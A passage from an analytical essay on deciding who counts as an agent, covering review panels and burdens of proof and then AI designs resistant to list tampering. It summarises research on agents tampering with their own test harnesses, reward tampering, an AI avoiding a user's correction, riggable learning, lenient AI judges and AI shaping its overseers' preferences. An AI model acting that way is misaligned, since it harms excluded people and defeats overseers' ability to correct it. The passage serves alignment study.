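Birch would have panels reconsider their decisions periodically and whenever important new evidence appears. This helps beings that were wrongly excluded, but each review also gives an interested party another opportunity to get a being excluded. Suppose every yearly review has a 5% chance of wrongly excluding the octopus. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one wrongful exclusion is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If an exclusion took effect only after a second, independent panel confirmed it, the yearly chance would fall to 0.25% and the twenty-year chance to about 5%. The protection would be much weaker if the two panels shared a prejudice.

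Someone must also be able to bring an appeal, and the groups that sued over laboratory rats and mice had no standing. A right of appeal for octopuses would therefore have to specify who may appeal on their behalf, and at least some of those people should not depend on the aquarium for their income.

### When a developer assesses its own AI

AI companies have a large stake in the status of their systems and control most of the evidence. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says that it sets out the company's intentions for the values and behaviour of its AI model Claude and that it plays a crucial role in training. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* quotes a sentence that calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*,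 reports that the company entertains the idea that Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status.

Admitting uncertainty about whether its product matters morally is less convenient for a company than denying that it does, because the admission invites demands for protection. But the admission may also make the product seem more impressive, so by itself it is weak evidence of impartiality. It also leaves the company as judge. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes the company's own "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority. The constitution lists several Claude models among its authors, but their opinions aren't independent evidence, because Anthropic uses the same document to train them.

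Outside assessment has been limited. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it let a research group, Eleos AI Research, interview the model about its welfare. Such interviews are vulnerable to the gaming problem that Andrews and Birch described. A company could sincerely promise not to favour the convenient conclusion, but outsiders can check this only if they can study the model themselves. Birch would require a licence for any company whose work creates even a small risk of sentient AI, with a code of practice that includes transparency.

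### Who appoints the panel?

All these safeguards need somebody to choose the judges, and an interested party can choose people who will agree with him. A minister appoints the members of the Animal Sentience Committee, according to UFAW's *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law* (2022). The environment department, Defra, provides its secretariat. The department also supports the food, farming and fishing industries, according to its *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report on XL Bullies* (2026). *Written evidence submitted by Dr Steven McCulloch (AWB0041)* had recommended an independent body with at least 15 to 20 members, which would be harder to fill with allies.

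A lottery prevents anyone from choosing who sits on a panel. If 2% of adults earn their living from animals, a random panel of 150 will include about three of them. But a lottery limits the influence only of interests that few people share. If most people like cheap meat, most of the panel will too.

The organisers still choose the experts and the options. In Climate Assembly UK, experts drew up the shortlist of proposals. Almost everyone on the panel supported better forest management, but they didn't choose between specific plans, though the political parties' promises ranged from 30 million to 100 million new trees a year. Birch would publish the options in advance and let outsiders force the panel to consider others. An organiser could still frame the question badly, but critics could respond before the vote.

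### Cheap agents and the burden of proof

A presumption of inclusion invites abuse by people who can make agents cheaply. Suppose the city has to count every registered program as an agent until an inspector shows that it isn't one. If each copy costs a cent and each inspection costs €200, a man can spend €100 on 10,000 programs and leave the city with a €2 million inspection bill. The danger exists even without fraud. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of Birch's book and two others, considers the possibility that near-future AI systems really could together matter enough to outweigh human interests, and finds that all three books play down such radical implications.

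Birch's framework is less exposed to manipulation by copying than a rule about empowerment. If a system is a sentience candidate, Birch would have us consider proportionate precautions against its suffering. One rule against tormenting such systems could protect 10,000 copies without giving them 10,000 shares of a computer. He would also discount any sign of sentience that a system or its designer may have learned to produce, though an owner could use the same rule to dismiss a real agent.

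The city could instead put the burden of proof on whichever outsider gains from the decision. The aquarium owner saves money if the octopus doesn't count, so he would have to show that it isn't an agent. The man gets a larger share if his programs count, so he would have to show that they are agents and pay for the inspection, though one test could cover all identical copies.

This arrangement would have to exempt the being itself from the burden of proof, because an octopus also gains from being counted as an agent and can't prove anything. The man could then have each program apply in its own name, and the inspectors would have to find out who was behind the applications before deciding who had to prove what.

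## Can an AI be designed so that changing who counts gains it nothing?

Panels, lotteries and burdens of proof restrain owners and officials. They are less effective against an AI that keeps its own list of agents, because it can remove someone from the list without asking for approval. A designer could instead try to build the AI so that it has no reason to remove anyone.

Tampering with a list of people is still a theoretical danger, but AI systems do tamper with their own scores. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used an AI auditor to check agents that rewrite their own code. The auditor flagged tampering in 18% to 85% of the rounds, depending on the system. The evidence that an AI will rewrite its own goal is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes an experiment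 in which language models did so, but only in fewer than 1% of trials and after artificial training on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at.

### Scoring tomorrow by today's list

The simplest design makes the AI judge every possible future by the list of who counts that it holds before it acts. In the care home, where the residents have 3, 3 and 0 bits of power, dropping the third resident then no longer raises the total P from −0.32 to 2.00, because the AI still counts her at zero. If the AI drops her, it also won't buy her the device tomorrow that would have raised P to 1.42, so the edit leaves P 1.74 bits lower than it would have been. Even if neglecting her freed enough staff time to give each of the others a fourth bit, P would reach only −0.17.

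Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analysed the same idea for AI systems that learn from rewards in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They credit it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of themselves. In their example, an AI moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. It is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards it for rocks. A user in the grid corrects the mistake if the AI walks past, and the AI can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-seeking AI changes them so that it is rewarded for both rocks and diamonds, and collects everything.

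An AI that scores the future by its current reward function has no reason to do that. But if it foresees that being corrected would make it stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and keeps the mistake. If it plans as though it will always pursue its current goal, it neither avoids the user nor touches the squares, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

Suppose a clerical error leaves a fourth resident off the care home's list. An AI that protects its list would try to stop the engineers from adding him, because he would then get some of the money that would otherwise go to the other three. An AI that is indifferent to changes would let the engineers add him, but it would also let a dishonest manager delete the paralysed woman. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between these designs depends on whether protecting the goal from accidents matters more than letting users change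 it.

Neither version helps if training has already taught the AI to overlook the third resident, because the AI will then leave her out when it scores each future.

### Evidence the AI cannot steer

A designer who doesn't trust any initial list of who counts could have the AI learn it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* what can go wrong when a learner chooses its own evidence. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever a parent recommends, and would earn rewards more easily as a banker. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother.

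Suppose the AI in the care home has to ask one of two doctors whether the third resident counts. If it knows that the first will say yes and the second no, it asks the second and gains 2.32 bits. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the AI's choices change the verdict it can expect. If each doctor is equally likely to say yes or no, the resident has a 50% chance of counting whichever doctor the AI asks, and the process is unriggable. But the doctors may still disagree, and then the resident's status depends on which one the AI happens to ask. The process is uninfluenceable if the verdict depends only on facts outside the AI's control, for example if both doctors read the same reliable scan and always agree.

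An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want the other side to win instead. It makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning, though its chance of ending up with either goal is still one half. An AI could similarly swap the labels on two patients' brain scans. Until someone reads the scans, each patient's chance of counting is unchanged, but each will get the other's verdict.

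A learner may also avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple programs in a grid that contained both parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary learner asked neither of them and took the money, much like the players in the money game who chose not to click. An AI that is undecided about whether the third resident counts has the same incentive. Its expected score is ½ × 1.42 + ½ × 2.00 = 1.71 if it buys her the device without asking, but only 1.42 if it first asks a doctor who is certain to say that she counts.

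The proposed remedy is to make the learner follow an answer it can't affect. If people told an AI to pursue whatever goal an envelope will contain in an hour, it could write the goal itself. If they told it to pursue the goal the envelope would have contained if they had never switched the AI on, writing in the envelope would gain it nothing. The care home's AI could use the list that the doctors would have drawn up without it. In the grid, a program that worked this way went straight to the stethoscope.

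Everitt and colleagues discuss another version, in which the AI treats every answer as evidence about a hidden fact. It then has no reason to prefer one answer to another, but it has a reason to seek better evidence, perhaps by interrogating people. In the care home, it might prick the third resident's skin every night to see whether she reacts. The designer also has to specify how the answers relate to the fact, and if they get this wrong, the AI may dismiss a genuine correction as a mistake.

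Agency makes this harder because there may be no fact about whether an octopus is an agent until somebody chooses a reference frame. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that uninfluenceable learning requires people to decide a great deal in advance, including what "asking" and "parent" mean. Their experiments illustrate the theory, but they used a grid of twelve squares, so they don't show that anyone could build such a learner for a care home.

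### A classifier with nothing to gain

Another design has one system decide who counts and a separate system act on the answer. Engineers would never reward the first system for a high total.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could do this job. It estimates the probability that a statement is true, and its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it. It treats most texts as records of what somebody claimed. If the aquarium owner writes that octopuses are simple creatures, the predictor learns that he wrote this, not that it is true. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that steers people towards serious harm. Such a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors, and nothing in the training rewards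 it for finding them.

But a single error is enough to exclude the third resident, and the proof concerns harms that one mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes due to a lack of data, and it assumes that nobody has slanted the data. Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the predictor would discover moral truths. It might predict whether an octopus will follow the crabs to another tank, but people would still have to decide whether that is enough for the octopus to count. The system is a theoretical proposal, and its designers don't yet have a complete method for labelling the texts.

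Tests of existing AI judges suggest that removing the reward may not be enough. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge whether other models' answers were safe, and sometimes added a sentence about the consequences, such as that low scores would get the other model shut down. The judges had nothing to gain, but they tended to become more lenient. One of them flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful answers without the sentence, and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release to millions of users. The reasoning it wrote out for 4,560 judgements never mentioned the consequences.

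The judges were assessing harmful text, so the result may not carry over to agency. It suggests that a classifier should not be given information about what depends on its verdict. That would be hard in a care home, where some of what is at stake could be inferred from any question about whether a paralysed woman counts as an agent.

The acting AI may also control what the classifier sees. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grids, an AI can cover part of its camera with pictures of diamonds. The care home's AI could never point a camera at the third resident. To prevent this, nurses would have to send their own records to the classifier.

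### Limiting how hard the AI optimises

A designer can also accept that the score will be wrong somewhere and limit how hard the AI pursues it. Heitzig and Potham do this with the parameter β. Their AI chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-term score. The table uses P as the score and gives the AI three options for the paralysed resident.

| β | Do nothing (−0.32) | Buy the device (1.42) | Drop her (2.00) |
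|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 11% | 36% | 54% |
| 10 | under 1% | 2% | 98% |

No value of β makes the device more likely than exclusion, because a low β only makes the AI choose more randomly.

The limit works better if the AI starts from habits people trust. Suppose it imitates nurses who buy the device half the time, do nothing almost half the time, and stop counting a resident once in a million decisions. The AI multiplies the probability of each choice by 2^(βQ), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With β = 10, it nearly always buys the device and stops counting the resident about once in 8,700 decisions. With β = 30, it stops counting her 28% of the time, because the higher β gives enough extra weight to Q to offset how rarely the nurses make that choice.

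*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar calculation with five possible outputs. When the score overrated bad outputs that were rare at first, moderate optimisation raised the true quality from 0.31 to about 0.67, and further optimisation cut it to 0.40. When the score overrated an output that was already common, quality fell from the start. If nurses often overlook patients who can't speak, an AI that imitates them will already do so often, as in the second case, and even gentle optimisation could make the neglect worse.

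The theory supports some restraint. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a capable enough AI that maximises a flawed goal will cause a catastrophe unless the goal contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. If the AI's abilities are limited enough, some flawed goals still lead to better results than people get today. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training a language model on a flawed score gives worse results as the score's errors grow and as the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks.

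A designer can also limit how far ahead the AI plans. *MONA* (2025) proposes rewarding each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. It demonstrates the method in three settings, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeats the one in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. An AI trained this way would have little reason to spend a week arranging for the nurses' records to disappear. But deleting a name takes one step, and *MONA* reduces only cheating that takes many steps, so preventing the deletion would require other safeguards.

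None of these limits corrects errors in the AI's model of the world. If the model merges the third resident with her healthy husband, even a gentle optimiser will neglect her, so Heitzig and Potham's warning about "convenient" but inaccurate models applies at any β. Heitzig and Potham tried soft maximisation in a small grid, and they say it still needs tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings and thorough checks by independent critics.

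### Births, deaths and newcomers

The table shows how each design handles four changes that a list of agents must accommodate. It assumes that nothing else protects the list.

| | A birth | A death | A newly made AI system | A newly discovered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's list of names | The baby doesn't count until somebody adds her. | The dead person stays in the total at 0 bits. | Copies add nothing, but a genuine agent is ignored too. | It doesn't count until somebody adds it. |
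| Evidence the AI can't steer | The AI may count the baby and still prefer that she had not been born. | The AI may learn correctly that nobody is left to count. | A list from a world without the AI omits anything the AI built. | New evidence can add it, unless the list comes from a world without that evidence. |
| Separate classifier | It can recognise the baby, but the AI may still discourage births. | It correctly removes the dead person, which can raise the score. | It can reject fakes, but the AI may build real agents to raise a sum. | It can add the agent if its data and criteria are good enough. |
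| Limited optimisation | The AI discourages births less strongly. | The AI has a weaker reason to let people die. | The AI makes fewer copies for the sake of its score. | It doesn't help the AI notice the agent. |

If an AI freezes the rule "count every living agent", the third resident's death still raises its score, even though nobody has changed the rule. If it freezes a list of names instead, her death gains it nothing. Learning and classification can't solve this without such a list, because it is accurate to classify her as dead.

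A list of names also stops Heitzig and Potham's formula from penalizing births, because a baby who isn't on today's list can't lower the total. An AI that guards its list may still object because it foresees that the nurses will add the baby tomorrow and that its future self will then spend money on her instead of on the residents. An indifferent AI wouldn't plan around that change, but it would have no reason to order the baby a cot until the nurses add her.

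If the AI uses the list of agents that doctors would have made without it, a program the AI wrote to increase its total would never appear on the list, as the designer intends. But the list would also, oddly, leave out a child whose parents met because the AI introduced them, and an animal whose agency scientists discovered with the AI's help.

### A frozen list or one that people can amend

A list of names can't stay unchanged forever, because everyone on it will be dead after about 120 years. An unchanging rule lasts longer, but so do its mistakes. An AI that still followed the original American Animal Welfare Act of 1966 would protect hamsters in laboratories but not pigs. People therefore need some way to amend the definition.

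An AI may influence the people who amend the definition. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. An AI that gains when octopuses stop counting as agents may be unable to edit the city's definition itself, but it might write the briefing papers for the panel that amends it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem that arises when people's preferences change. In one example, Bob hates conspiracy theories but would come to love them if an AI kept showing them to him. If the AI scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, it loses 100 points for showing him the first theory and gains 100 for each later one, so it soon scores higher by converting him. If it always scores by what he wanted at the start, it leaves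 him alone. But if Bob already loves conspiracy theories at the start, the same rule leads the AI to keep him that way and to draw him back if he changes his mind.

A city's definition of agency can change, just as Bob's preferences can. An AI that scores its actions by the city's future definition gains by persuading the city to stop counting octopuses, while one that uses the current definition gains by preventing the city from ever adding bees. Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that lets the AI act only when the result would be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. Under that rule, Bob's AI can't act. An AI that needed approval under every definition the city might adopt would often be unable to act too, since people who count embryos and people who don't will disagree about many medical decisions. All eight objectives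 that Carroll and colleagues compare either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

Giving humans the final say doesn't remove the conflict. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI pursuing a goal treats the people who set and enforce that goal as one more part of the environment to shape. Everitt and colleagues suggest weakening its motive to influence them by having it learn from evidence it can't steer and making it indifferent to whether people change how it learns. If the AI started to exclude people wrongly, its overseers could turn off the learning and make it follow a fixed list of who counts, and it would have no reason to stop them.

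For a rule about who counts as an agent, this would mean that only people could approve an amendment, that they would rely on evidence the AI hadn't selected, and that the AI would plan as if the rule would stay the same. The AI would still obey whoever had the authority, including a city council that wanted to stop counting octopuses as agents to save money. Nobody has tested this arrangement on the question of who counts.

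Everitt and colleagues' result also assumes that the AI's goal is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the AI does. A public definition violates this assumption because people react to it. If the care home publishes its list, a rich man's family might pay for new equipment once they see his name there, so the AI would have a reason to get him added even though it scores the future by the old list. Keeping the list secret would remove that reason, but then the third resident's daughter couldn't check whether her mother was still on it.
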